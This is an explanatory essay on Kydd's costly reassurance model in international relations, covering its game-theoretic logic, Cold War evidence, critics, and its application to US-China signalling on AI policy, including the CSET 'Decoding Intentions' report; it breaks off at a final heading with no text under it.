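# Kydd's costly reassurance model and AI trust-building between great powers

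## How does Kydd explain mistrust between states, and how can a state overcome it?

Costly reassurance is a theory in international relations that explains how two rival states might come to trust each other when neither can observe what the other wants. The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed it in a series of game-theoretic models between 1997 and 2005. In the theory, a state with peaceful aims can prove them by taking a risk that a state with aggressive aims would not want to take. Writers on AI policy now apply the broader notion of costly signals to the United States and China, but Kydd had arms races and the Cold War in mind, and his models are easiest to follow in that setting.

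### The security dilemma and the spiral

Kydd's theory starts from the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make another less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasted this with ordinary life, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars. States have few options like that. Between the world wars, Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy able to do that could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, whatever the British intended. When Germany started building a powerful fleet before 1914, the British objected that it could only be an offensive weapon aimed at them. Jervis agreed that the fleet was an anti-British instrument, but he pointed out that the Germans also knew Britain could seize their colonies and trade in any quarrel.

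This can easily lead to a spiral, in which each side arms in response to the other and both grow more suspicious. Jervis attributed much of this to psychology. According to Acemoglu and Wolitzky's (2024) summary of his work in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, misperception came from psychological factors, errors of judgement and other systematic mistakes. Kydd asked whether leaders who reasoned well could avoid spirals, as they could if such mistakes were the only cause.

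### An arms race without bias

Kydd gave his first answer in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997). In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (2013), Acharya and Ramsay write that, to their knowledge, it was the first formal treatment of the security dilemma with incomplete information, meaning that the players do not know each other's preferences.

In Kydd's model, each of two states knows its own motives, called its type, but can only estimate its rival's. A security-seeking state prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperative rival, while an expansionist state ("greedy" in Kydd's article) prefers to exploit. Before play begins, each state gathers private intelligence about the other's type, which is right more often than it is wrong. Intelligence that the rival is expansionist makes a state fearful, and intelligence that it is security-seeking makes a state trusting. Neither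 state knows what intelligence its rival has received, so each is unsure about both the other's motives and what the other believes about its own. Kydd needed both kinds of doubt because the spiral in the model depends on the difference between trusting and fearful states.

The game lasts two rounds. States can attack in either round but can build arms only in the first, since weapons built in the second would come too late for any war. Arms races and wars are costly, and striking first brings an advantage. Without that advantage, Kydd notes, two security seekers would be in no danger of war with each other. The game is too short for states to cooperate out of fear of later punishment, as players do in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

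An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In the equilibrium that produces a spiral, trusting security seekers hold back and all other states build. Expansionists build because arms are useful to them, and fearful security seekers build because they expect to meet expansionists. To use invented numbers, if a state thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is expansionist, and that half of all security seekers are fearful enough to build, then out of 100 such rivals, 30 build because they are expansionist, 35 build because they are afraid and 35 do not build. Since 30 of the 65 builders are expansionist, a state that sees its rival build should raise its estimate from 30% to about 46%. This reasoning is correct and unbiased, but it makes the state more suspicious of the 35 fearful rivals as well as the 30 expansionist ones. Rivals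 that build out of fear therefore give the state a reason to arm as well.

Suspicion can also fall in this equilibrium, because a state that does not build thereby shows that it is a trusting security seeker. The harder case is the security seeker that is afraid. Kydd found a further equilibrium in which even this state can refrain from building. By his account, weak states and states for which arms races and wars are especially costly are the likeliest to hold back as a way of signalling benign intentions. (A plausible intuition is that such states gain the most if the race stops.)

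### Why talk is not enough

A fearful state might announce that it means no harm, but an expansionist state would announce the same thing. Game theorists call such a statement cheap talk, meaning that making it places the same burden, usually none, on every type of sender. Kydd's article gives an example from the Anglo-German naval race. In 1907 the kaiser told a reporter from the *Daily Telegraph* that Germany was building its navy against the Japanese. The claim only made relations with Britain worse.

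A costly signal is an act that is less attractive to a sender with bad intentions than to an honest one because of what the sender gives up or risks. Kydd argued in 1997 that the size of the act matters. An aggressor can easily copy a concession of little military importance, and one of no military importance amounts to cheap talk, so a persuasive concession needs "some middling value of risk" without requiring the state to give up too much. The later models are largely attempts to work out how much risk that is.

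Theorists disagree about how much talk helps. Acharya and Ramsay studied states that are unsure whether military technology favours attack or defence, and found many situations in which talking first does not improve cooperation. But they also cite work by Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström in which talk raises the chance of cooperation between states that are unsure about each other's costs of arming. Kydd's argument requires only that states often can't tell an honest state from a dishonest one by words alone.

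### How much trust is enough

Kydd defines trust as the probability a state assigns to its rival being security-seeking, rather than as a feeling or a relationship, as in ordinary speech. This definition makes it possible to ask how much trust a state needs.

Each side can cooperate or defect, where defecting might mean arming, cheating on an agreement or attacking. Each state faces four possible outcomes: mutual cooperation (CC), exploiting a rival that cooperates (DC), mutual defection (DD) and cooperating while the rival defects (CD). A security seeker prefers CC to DC, as in Rousseau's Stag Hunt, where each hunter would rather share a stag than leave to chase a rabbit, but will chase the rabbit if he expects the others to. An expansionist state prefers DC to CC and does better by defecting whatever its rival does, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A security seeker's problem is that it doesn't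 know which of these preferences its rival has.

Let p be its trust in the rival, and suppose that a security-seeking rival would cooperate and an expansionist one would defect. Cooperating is then worth p × CC + (1 − p) × CD on average, and defecting is worth p × DC + (1 − p) × DD. Setting the first at least equal to the second and solving for p gives the minimum trust threshold, the lowest level of trust at which a security-seeking state will cooperate:

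p ≥ (DD − CD) / [(CC − DC) + (DD − CD)]

The term DD − CD is the harm a state suffers by cooperating alone when it could have defected too. The term CC − DC is what a security seeker gains by returning cooperation instead of exploiting it. If the payoffs are CC = 4, DC = 3, DD = 1 and CD = 0, both terms equal 1 and the threshold is 0.5. If betrayal is much worse, with CD = −3, the harm rises to 4 and the threshold to 0.8. This fits Jervis's view that fear of exploitation is the strongest driver of the security dilemma. Two states with compatible aims can still need a great deal of trust before either will cooperate.

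Trust must also be mutual. Even a security seeker that is quite sure of its rival will defect if it expects the rival to be too suspicious to cooperate. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, who restate Kydd's model in a simpler form, show that if either side's mistrust is high enough, conflict is the only equilibrium, even when both sides prefer peace.

Kydd thought that such tragic spirals between two states that both want only security were rare, and probably a small share of the conflicts we observe, especially as states get better information about each other. Acemoglu and Wolitzky accept this result for a game played once. But they find that when the game repeats, and a state cannot tell when its rival has misread one of its actions, tragic conflict can remain quite likely even as misreadings become extremely rare. Kydd's claim that tragedy is rare is therefore weaker than his basic point that spirals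 do not need irrational leaders.

### Reassurance in two steps

The threshold seems to leave distrustful states stuck, because they can't cooperate until they trust each other and they get no evidence for trust until one of them cooperates. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) looked for a way to overcome this problem, with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions at the end of the Cold War as the main case. Kydd developed the model further in the 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*.

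In Kydd's model, two states can overcome mistrust by first deciding whether to cooperate on only part of what is at stake. Each sees what the other did and revises its trust before they decide about the rest. The article's central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to achieve mutual cooperation.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested the model in the laboratory in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain why security seekers are more willing to cooperate early. Both types of state value their security, so both lose equally if a rival exploits them. But an expansionist state loses more by cooperating early because it also gives up a chance to exploit its rival, which a security seeker does not want to do.

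However, the expansionist may also have more to gain, because it can behave well in the first round, win its rival's trust, and then cheat when more is at stake. The first round therefore has to be important enough that an expansionist would rather cheat immediately, but not so important that even an honest state won't dare to cooperate. Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about each other, call this a "Goldilocks problem" and doubt that the right conditions ever occur.

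### A worked example

In the following simplified illustration, both sides move at the same time in each round, and the security seeker has the same payoffs as before.

| Outcome for the state | Security seeker | Expansionist |
|---|---|---|
| CC: both cooperate | 4 | 3 |
| DC: it exploits its rival | 3 | 5 |
| DD: both defect | 1 | 1 |
| CD: its rival exploits it | 0 | 0 |

Each side sees a 40% chance that the other is a security seeker. In a single round, a security seeker needs that chance to be at least 50% to cooperate, so two security seekers both defect and get a payoff of 1 each, when cooperating would have given them 4 each.

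The model then divides the stakes between two rounds, with share *a* in the first and 1 − *a* in the second. In a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which each type reveals itself by acting differently, security seekers cooperate in the first round and expansionists defect. In the second round, a security seeker cooperates only if both sides cooperated in the first.

With *a* = 0.6, an expansionist does better on average by defecting immediately than by mimicking a security seeker. If it defects immediately against a security seeker, it gets 5 on the first 0.6 of the stakes and 1 on the remaining 0.4, for a total of 3.4. Against another expansionist, it gets 1 overall. Weighted by the 0.4 chance of facing a security seeker and the 0.6 chance of facing an expansionist, these payoffs average 1.96. If it mimics a security seeker against a real one, it gets 3 on the first share and then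 exploits its trusting rival for 5 on the second, for a total of 3.8. Against another expansionist, mimicry gets it 0 on the first share and only 0.4 overall, which brings the weighted average to 1.76.

An honest state that cooperates gets the full 4 if its rival is also honest and 0.4 if it is not, an average of 1.84. If it defects, it gets 2.2 against an honest rival and 1 against a dishonest one, an average of 1.48, so it risks cooperating. The same calculation for a smaller and a larger first round gives the following results.

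| First-round share *a* | Expansionist defects | Expansionist mimics | Security seeker cooperates | Security seeker defects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.48 | 2.18 | 2.02 | 1.24 | Too small a signal |
| 0.6 | 1.96 | 1.76 | 1.84 | 1.48 | The signal works |
| 0.9 | 2.44 | 1.34 | 1.66 | 1.72 | Too risky |

When *a* is 0.3, an expansionist gives up little by cooperating in the first round and can still defect on the remaining 70% of the stakes. If every expansionist did so, first-round cooperation would not distinguish them from security seekers. Trust would stay at 0.4, below the threshold, and security seekers would defect on the remaining stakes. When *a* is 0.9, the expansionist reveals itself by defecting in the first round, but that round holds so much of the stakes that the security seeker prefers to defect too.

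Keeping *a* and p as variables in the same comparison gives the general limits. An expansionist gets 1 + 4p*a* by defecting and 1 + 4p − *a* − p*a* by mimicking, so it won't mimic if *a* is at least 4p/(1 + 5p). A security seeker gets 4p + (1 − p)(1 − *a*) by cooperating and 1 + 2p*a* by defecting, so it accepts the risk if *a* is at most 3p/(1 + p). With p at 0.4, any first round between about 0.53 and 0.86 of the total meets both conditions.

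Two security seekers who use this window end up with 4 each, and their trust rises from 0.4 to certainty. A security seeker that meets an expansionist learns the other state's type but gets only 0.4, when it would have had 1 by defecting throughout. Kydd's signal is costly in the sense that the sender risks a loss, though it may well not incur one.

Kydd's own game is more general, using algebra instead of the example's fixed numbers and allowing the two sides to start with different levels of trust. In Yoder and Haynes's presentation of it, which has simultaneous moves, the first-round payoffs are the second-round payoffs multiplied by a weight, α, rather than a share of a fixed total. Yoder and Haynes also describe what happens outside the window. If trust and first-round stakes are both low, expansionists bluff some of the time and security seekers respond by cooperating some of the time.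 If trust is high and first-round stakes are low, both types cooperate at first, and then the expansionists cheat.

### How far the result reaches

When trust is lower, the first step has to be smaller. At p = 0.2, the workable range in the example is both lower and narrower, at 0.4 to 0.5 of the stakes. Kydd concluded from this pattern that security seekers can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", provided they choose the right signals, in a passage of his 2005 book that Yoder and Haynes quote.

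The worked example does not support this. Its window closes entirely once trust falls below 1/11, or about 9%. Below that level, both types would be taking a risk on the small chance that the rival is honest. If it is, the security seeker gets 4 on the later stakes instead of 1, and the expansionist gets 5 instead of 1. The expansionist has more to gain, so it is more willing to take the risk, and any first step large enough to deter it would also deter the security seeker.

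Yoder and Haynes use payoffs that make the two prizes equal, and the same arithmetic then gives a window for α from 2p to 2p/(1 − 2p). This window exists for every positive p below one half, but when trust is 0.1 it runs only from 0.20 to 0.25. So, at least when both sides move at once, whether deeply distrustful states can reassure each other depends on how much an aggressor would gain from a successful deception. The condition in the 2000 article, that trustworthy states must be more willing to take risks than untrustworthy ones, is the safer statement of the theory.

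Even inside the window, the model shows only that reassurance is possible, because universal defection is also an equilibrium at every level of trust and for every way of dividing the stakes. If a state expects its rival to defect whatever the rival's type, cooperating first just loses it the first round. Kydd sets this equilibrium aside, arguing that states that trust each other enough would be unlikely to settle on defection when cooperation leaves both better off. That seems reasonable for states that already trust each other, but less so for a pair whose trust starts at 0.4, since each has to expect that an honest rival would take the same gamble at the same moment.

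## Does costly reassurance work, and what do its critics say?

### Gorbachev's concessions

Kydd's main evidence that a distrusted state can win its rival's trust comes from the last years of the Cold War, which his 2005 book covers in a full chapter. When Gorbachev took power in 1985, American leaders faced the problem that Kydd's model describes. Cooperating with him could end an expensive rivalry if he wanted only security, but it would weaken the West if he wanted a breathing space before competing again.

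In Kydd's reading, Western leaders came to believe Gorbachev because of what he gave up. Kydd calls the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 the "first important costly signal". It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and according to Brookings (2016), 2,692 were eliminated within three years of its entry into force. *Milestones*, a history of US foreign relations, describes it as the first treaty between the two countries to require them to destroy existing weapons, and notes that it also allowed intrusive inspections. To get the treaty, Gorbachev gave up the SS-23 missile and stopped tying the deal to limits on American missile defence. Those concessions matter because an expansionist would also be willing to sign a treaty that required no sacrifice.

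The treaty only partly reassured Western governments. On 15 February 1988, the British minister David Mellor welcomed it but told Parliament that Britain would judge Moscow by "deeds not words" and was waiting for a full withdrawal from Afghanistan (Hansard). Soviet troops left over the following year.

In December 1988, Gorbachev announced major cuts to Soviet forces in Eastern Europe and along the Chinese border, and asked for nothing in return (*Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session*, 1988). A week later, the British minister William Waldegrave called the cuts a welcome first step, but pointed out that they would only reduce the Soviet bloc's advantage in tanks and artillery from about 3 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1 (Hansard, 14 December 1988). CIA estimates released by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, show how much the speech surprised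 American officials and how reluctant the incoming Bush administration was to reciprocate even partly. The public seems to have been reassured sooner. In other documents from the National Security Archive (2018), senior Italian officials complain to an American envoy that people's fading fear of the Soviet Union will make defence spending hard to sustain.

The last and largest step came in 1989, when Moscow let its Eastern European allies choose their own governments. A Soviet spokesman named this policy the Sinatra Doctrine, after the song "My Way". By Kydd's account, the retreat from Europe eventually persuaded even the most suspicious observers.

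The sequence is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, even though each concession put more at stake and won over more of the doubters, as in the model. Kydd's models have many equilibria, so some version would fit almost any history, and Kydd uses the cases more to illustrate the theory than to test it. The Soviet economy was also failing, so Gorbachev may have pulled back partly because he could no longer afford the empire. In that case, the West was learning about Soviet weakness as well as Soviet motives.

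### A laboratory test

Researchers can't rerun history with a larger or smaller first concession, so Yoder and Haynes tested the two-round game in a laboratory at Purdue University. Their 321 subjects, nearly all undergraduates, played for money over 18 sessions and produced 8,046 observations. In each game, two randomly paired subjects each received a type, either security seeker or expansionist. In the second round, a security seeker earned $1 for mutual cooperation, 67 cents for exploiting a cooperative partner, 33 cents for mutual defection and nothing if the partner exploited it. An expansionist earned $1 for exploiting a cooperative partner and 67 cents for mutual cooperation, with the other payoffs unchanged.

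Subjects knew their own type and the odds that their partner was a security seeker, which Yoder and Haynes set at one third, one half or two thirds. With these payoffs, the minimum trust threshold is one half, so the three settings put trust below, at and above it. Yoder and Haynes also multiplied the first round's payoffs by a weight between 0.2 and 2 to vary its importance. After that round, subjects guessed their partner's type and said how sure they were. A correct guess earned them 50 cents.

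The direction of the results supports Kydd. Pairs of security seekers cooperated most often in the second round when the first had been moderately important. As the first round became more important, expansionists stopped cooperating sooner than security seekers did, so cooperation became better evidence of good intentions. Security seekers sent fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals when the first round mattered least and nearly 85% when it mattered most. Subjects noticed this, and a partner's cooperation raised their trust more when the stakes were higher.

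The amount of cooperation was much lower than the theory implies. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, two security seekers should always have cooperated in the second round. With all levels of trust pooled, they managed it just over 40% of the time at the best weight. When trust was two thirds, the best figure was 54%. When it was one third, they failed 60–80% of the time at weights between 0.4 and 1, a range that includes the two weights at which Kydd's signal should have worked perfectly. (A pair fails if either player defects. If the two players' choices were independent, a 54% success rate would mean that about 73% of individuals were cooperating.)

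Many of these failures came from excessive pessimism. Security seekers defected in the first round 43% of the time in conditions where cooperating had the higher expected payoff, given how the other subjects actually played. For example, with trust at two thirds and a weight of 0.6, cooperating first earned 91 cents on average and defecting first earned 65. The defectors were also worse at learning about their partners, and they did not improve with practice. A partner's cooperation raised their trust by 19 percentage points, compared with 25 for those who had cooperated, and they guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79%.

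Yoder and Haynes chose conditions that favoured the theory. Their student subjects knew the odds and payoffs exactly and saw every move clearly, which governments never do. Yoder and Haynes argue that officials probably reason better about such problems than students, so real leaders might come closer to Kydd's predictions. They may be right, but the students risked less than a dollar or so at a time, and someone responsible for a country's survival might well be more cautious. Governments also decide through committees and answer to voters. The experiment is better evidence that people respond to the cost of a signal than of how often two real states would succeed in reassuring each other.

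In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun ran survey experiments on how people interpret conciliatory signals. They found that those who most needed reassurance were the least likely to be moved by it.

### Can an honest state afford the signal?

Yoder and Haynes trace the offensive realists' Goldilocks problem to Evan Montgomery's 2006 article in *International Security* and to later work by Sebastian Rosato. Montgomery and Rosato both doubt that an honest state can usually risk a first step large enough to reveal its motives.

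Charles Glaser, who is more optimistic about signalling, argues that a state can show it does not plan to attack by buying arms that are useful mainly for defence. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains why this works only some of the time. When attack is cheaper than defence, an honest state that buys only defensive weapons gets less security for its money. When defence is cheaper, the honest state loses nothing by buying defensive weapons, but many expansionists will buy them too, and only the most ambitious will reveal themselves. Observers also often can't tell whether a state wants the leading weapons of its period for attack or defence.

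That leaves a middle case, in which observers can tell attack from defence and the two cost about the same. An honest state then gives up little by sticking to defence, while an expansionist gives up its chance of conquest. Montgomery's objection therefore rules out many military signals, but not all.

### How much does a state need to know?

Rosato goes further, arguing that great powers cannot know each other's intentions with any confidence and so have to prepare for the worst.

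Whether reassurance works depends largely on how much confidence cooperation requires. *The End of the Cold War*, a chapter on US-Soviet relations from 1985 to 1990, treats trust as confidence that the other side has benign intentions. In Kydd's theory, a state can cooperate with much less confidence than that. In the example from the previous section, a security seeker cooperates once it thinks there is an even chance that its rival is one too. Kydd and Glaser both point out that assuming the worst is also risky, because it guarantees a hostile relationship with a rival that might have been peaceful. Yoder and Haynes add that a rational state can't ignore evidence that an honest rival is more likely to produce than a dishonest one.

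This reply works well when a state could survive a mistake, but less well when a mistake could mean conquest. If the payoff from cooperating alone falls from 0 to −99 in the same example, the minimum trust threshold rises from 50% to 99%, and Kydd's model then requires nearly as much certainty as Rosato does. The disagreement is at least partly about how bad betrayal would be. Dividing the stakes into steps lets a state avoid risking everything at once, but some decisions are hard to divide.

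### When both sides are honest and know it

Acharya and Ramsay found that cooperation can fail even when both states are security seekers and know this about each other. In their model, neither state is sure whether military technology favours attack, and each gets its own slightly inaccurate reading of whether it does. A state should defect if its reading is very low, which means that attack has the advantage, while a high reading means that cooperation is the best reply to cooperation.

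Suppose each state cooperates whenever its reading is above some cutoff. A state at the cutoff thinks its rival's reading is equally likely to be higher or lower than its own, so it sees only an even chance that the rival will cooperate. If it needs better odds than that, it will defect. The cutoff must then be higher, but the same problem arises at every higher cutoff, so no reading is high enough for a state to cooperate. Both states may be sure that mutual cooperation is best, and that the other agrees, and still defect because of doubts further up the chain about what each thinks the other thinks.

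Talk often fails to help because a state that plans to defect still gains if its rival cooperates, so it will send whichever message encourages cooperation. Acharya and Ramsay show, for example, that if only one side can speak and has a finite list of messages, both sides always defect.

The argument works only if the minimum trust threshold is above one half. In one of Acharya and Ramsay's examples, the threshold is one third and the states can cooperate. They say their assumptions fit the situation before the First World War, when leaders disagreed about the advantages of attack, better than the one before the Second. They also say they have no theory of when each kind of situation arises. Their model leaves out costly signals, which they suspect would often work. So their result weakens the case for diplomacy that relies on talk, but it doesn't refute Kydd's mechanism.

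### Rising powers and the cost of honesty

Some of the theory's limits come from how Kydd built the models. States can only cooperate or defect, so they can't tailor a gesture to a suspicious audience or design a test that would make a rival reveal itself. In most of the book's models, either the game ends before states can act on what they have learned, or they learn from intelligence reports rather than each other's behaviour, which leaves little room for bluffing and probing. The reassurance game does let states learn from each other's moves and then act, but it keeps the balance of power fixed between rounds.

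Yoder argues that shifting power makes reassurance much harder. A rising state with expansionist aims has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, because revealing its aims could provoke stronger states to stop its rise. Other states can therefore learn little from its cooperation about what it will do later. Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s, which cooperated with institutions led by the United States. A peaceful China would have done this, but so would an ambitious China that wanted to keep growing. American officials knew this, so they hedged.

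In the worked example, with trust at 0.4, an expansionist state that stands to gain 5 from later betrayal will reveal itself if the first round contains at least 53% of the stakes. If growing power raises that gain to 8, the first round must contain at least 67%. An honest state will still risk at most 86%, so the workable range narrows from 53–86% to 67–86%.

Yoder compares this with coercive bargaining, in which a state tries to convince its rival that it will fight over something they both want. A rising state that stands firm today will be even more willing to fight when it is stronger, so its rise makes its threats more credible. An honest sender can also lose very little by making a threat. A leader who publicly promises to defend a territory and means it won't face the political penalty for backing down, but a bluffer might. Theorists call this tying hands, and contrast it with sinking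 costs, in which the sender gives something up whether or not it is honest.

Reassurance mostly involves sunk costs. A state that cuts its army becomes more vulnerable to third countries as well as to the rival it wants to reassure. An arms control treaty is convincing only if its terms favour the other side, because an expansionist state would also sign a treaty that favoured itself. Public promises are less useful, because voters who distrust the rival are unlikely to punish a leader for breaking a promise to make concessions. Honest states may therefore send only weak signals, which dishonest states can copy.

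The receiver can also struggle to tell what a signal is about. China might want control of the South China Sea for its natural resources, military power, control over shipping or reasons of national identity. The United States would find a China that cares about identity much less worrying than one that wants to control trade routes, so China has an incentive to say its motive is identity whether or not that is true. In bargaining, the incentive is reversed. During the 1960s the United States let the Soviets know it would not fight over Czechoslovakia, which made its promise to defend Berlin more believable.

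Yoder does not conclude that reassurance is impossible. A declining power could maintain limited containment whatever its rival does, so that an expansionist rival gains less by hiding its aims. Or it could withdraw from a region and see how the rising state uses the freedom. Either would give it better information, but containment would cause some friction with an honest rival, and withdrawal would leave it somewhat exposed to a dishonest one.

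### Reform at home as a signal abroad

A government can also reveal its aims through its actions at home. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue that leaders' domestic choices shape their international reputations, perhaps as much as their past foreign policy does. Domestic signals have a large advantage over cutting an army, which is dangerous if the rival doesn't do the same. The benefits of freeing political prisoners or loosening censorship depend much less on what the rival does.

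This could help states whose trust is too low for any gesture abroad. In the worked example, no first step works when trust is only 5%. But each government may be able to begin with a domestic reform that an honest government would want anyway. An expansionist that copies the reform gains only if its rival is honest, because it can then exploit that rival later for 5 instead of settling for 1. At 5% trust, the expected gain is 0.2. An expansionist will therefore refuse any reform that lowers its payoff by more than 0.2, so adopting such a reform shows that a government is honest. Reforming doesn't expose an honest government to exploitation, so its first step doesn't have to be small.

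Domestic reforms can reassure other states only if a government's domestic preferences are linked to its foreign ones. A rival would learn nothing from a reform that peaceful and aggressive governments want equally. The reforms need not be liberal. After a military coup in South Korea in 1961, American officials worried about the new leader Park Chung-hee's past Communist ties. His crackdown on Communists at home helped to reassure them, and he visited the White House before the end of the year.

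Domestic signals may also fill a gap in Kydd's account of Gorbachev. In 1986, a year before the INF Treaty, Gorbachev let the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov return from internal exile, and the American secretary of state George Shultz later wrote that this impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest sceptics. Gorbachev went on to relax censorship and legalise some private business. By May 1988, months before the UN speech and with Soviet troops still in Afghanistan, Reagan was saying that his phrase "evil empire" belonged to "another time, another era". So American trust probably began to rise before the first signal on Kydd's list. How much the reforms contributed is hard to judge, because they overlapped with the foreign concessions and because Gorbachev also wanted them to revive the Soviet economy, a goal an expansionist might have shared.

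## Which costly signals have been proposed for AI, and what have Washington and Beijing sent?

### The CSET report

Costly signals entered the AI policy debate mainly through *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The researchers worried that governments and companies competing to deploy AI would misread each other and escalate by accident.

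CSET's "Decoding Intentions" defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will suffer a political, reputational or monetary loss if it fails to carry out a promise or threat. In Kydd's related model, the sender instead risks being exploited.

CSET's four types of signal come from Quek (2020), *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. Quek started from James Fearon's 1997 work on how a state shows resolve, meaning its willingness to fight if challenged. Fearon had described two mechanisms, tying hands and sinking costs. Quek noticed that they differ in when the sender bears the cost and in whether that cost depends on what it does later, which allows two more combinations. Quek cites Kydd's 2005 book only in a list of works on trust and reassurance, so the four mechanisms come from the theory of threats.

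The table shows each type of costly signal, its cost in one version of Quek's experiments (on a scale from 0 to 10), and an AI example from CSET.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Net cost if it keeps its word | Net cost if it breaks its word | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | 0 | 10 | Publicly committing to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | Now | 10 | 10 | Building facilities to test AI |
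| Installment costs | Later | 10 | 10 | Keeping account of how data centres use AI chips |
| Reducible costs | Now | 0 | 10 | Investing in AI models that are easier to interpret |

Quek's own examples are military. If the United States builds a nuclear base on an ally's territory, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. Quek estimates the upkeep at about $260 million a year for a base with 20 warheads. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, John F. Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from Guantánamo. This was a reducible cost, because the evacuation would have been useful if war had come.

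In December 2017, Quek told 1,707 American adults that one country had threatened another with war over territory, and asked how likely the first country was to carry out the threat. With a cost of 10, all four mechanisms made the threat more believable. With a cost of 2, only reducible costs did. These results may not carry over to AI agreements, because every scenario involved a threat rather than a promise of restraint.

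The difference matters because a signal of resolve can make a rival more afraid. Building bomb shelters, for example, makes a threat to fight more credible, which alarms a nervous neighbour. American controls on chip exports have a similar effect. They cost American companies sales, so they are good evidence that Washington is serious about staying ahead of China, but they don't reassure Beijing.

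One test of whether a signal reassures is what a state with bad intentions would lose by sending it. Most of CSET's examples do poorly on this test. An expansionist state would want testing facilities and interpretable models anyway, because it needs weapons that work and models that follow orders. A false promise to test models would hurt such a state only if someone found out. Chip accounting does better, provided that a rival can check the figures, because a state planning a secret bid for dominance would have to disclose the computing power it was counting on.

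### Noisy signals

The report's case studies cover military AI, the US government's promotion of "democratic AI" and the release of large language models by private companies. Democratic AI has protections for human rights, civil liberties and privacy built into it. CSET warns that promoting it can be costly in ways Washington did not intend, since it may strain relations with partners who don't share those values and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy. Promoting democratic AI also seems unlikely to reassure Beijing, which could easily see it as a campaign against the Chinese government.

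Companies also make signals harder to interpret. They do much of the innovation, their interests can differ from those of their home governments, and they may weigh the costs of a signal differently. A rival that sees an American company hold back a product has to guess whether the company is following national policy, has safety concerns or hasn't finished the product.

Openness can also conflict with security, because a government that wants to prove its AI programme is limited may have to show a rival things it would rather keep secret. CSET advises policymakers to consider how and through which channel to reveal a capability, as well as whether to reveal it. Its *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also recommends including costly signals in tabletop exercises with allies and competitors, so that each side learns how the others interpret them.

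### The dispute at OpenAI

The report's best-known passage compares OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI had published a "system card" describing the risks of GPT-4. Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released a similar product, and the report classed the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost. The Decoder's article *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* quotes the report's judgement that Anthropic had avoided the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to encourage.

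Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. Futurism, citing a *New York Times* article, reports that chief executive Sam Altman reprimanded her in an email and said the paper put the company at risk during a Federal Trade Commission investigation. Toner told the board that she wished she had phrased things better. A source told *The New Yorker* that Altman then tried to turn board members against each other to force Toner out. According to The Decoder, Altman called the approach "ham-fisted" but denied being manipulative. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023. He returned less than five days later, and Toner lost her seat.

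The dispute came up again in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, where former board member Tasha McCauley testified that Altman had misled the board. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, this included giving another board member a false account of McCauley's intentions towards Toner.

Anthropic's delay was a stronger signal than a system card, because a company that cared only about revenue would have been reluctant to copy it. But it showed only what Anthropic's priorities were at the time. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development when safety measures fell behind, arguing that stopping alone would not help if its rivals carried on. In November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated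 that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

### From Lima to Washington

Washington and Beijing have mostly exchanged statements. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. An aggressive state would have lost almost nothing by agreeing, because its leaders also want to decide for themselves when to launch, and neither government offered the other a way to check compliance.

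Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 produced new channels for consultation but little on technology. In DigiChina's specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology.

In July, news emerged that Washington wanted talks on AI. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators attributed this to American fear of losing the AI race. Gorbachev's concessions raised a similar doubt about motive, but an offer of talks is even harder to interpret because it concedes so little.

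The US made its proposal on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Sedensky (2026) reports in *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* that Bessent suggested a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, and said he wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". Trump was meanwhile resisting calls to slow AI development, arguing that a slowdown would help China catch up.

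Agreement followed within a week, during Xi's state visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides' official texts, which match closely. The two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China's State Council "in November 2026". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but that the Chinese text calls it AI throughout.

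A state with bad intentions would lose very little by joining this dialogue. It could attend every meeting, learn what worries its rival and carry on with its plans. It would lose slightly more by joining the incident channel, because it might have to admit embarrassing failures, but it could keep quiet about the worst ones.

### Shenzhen and the missing session

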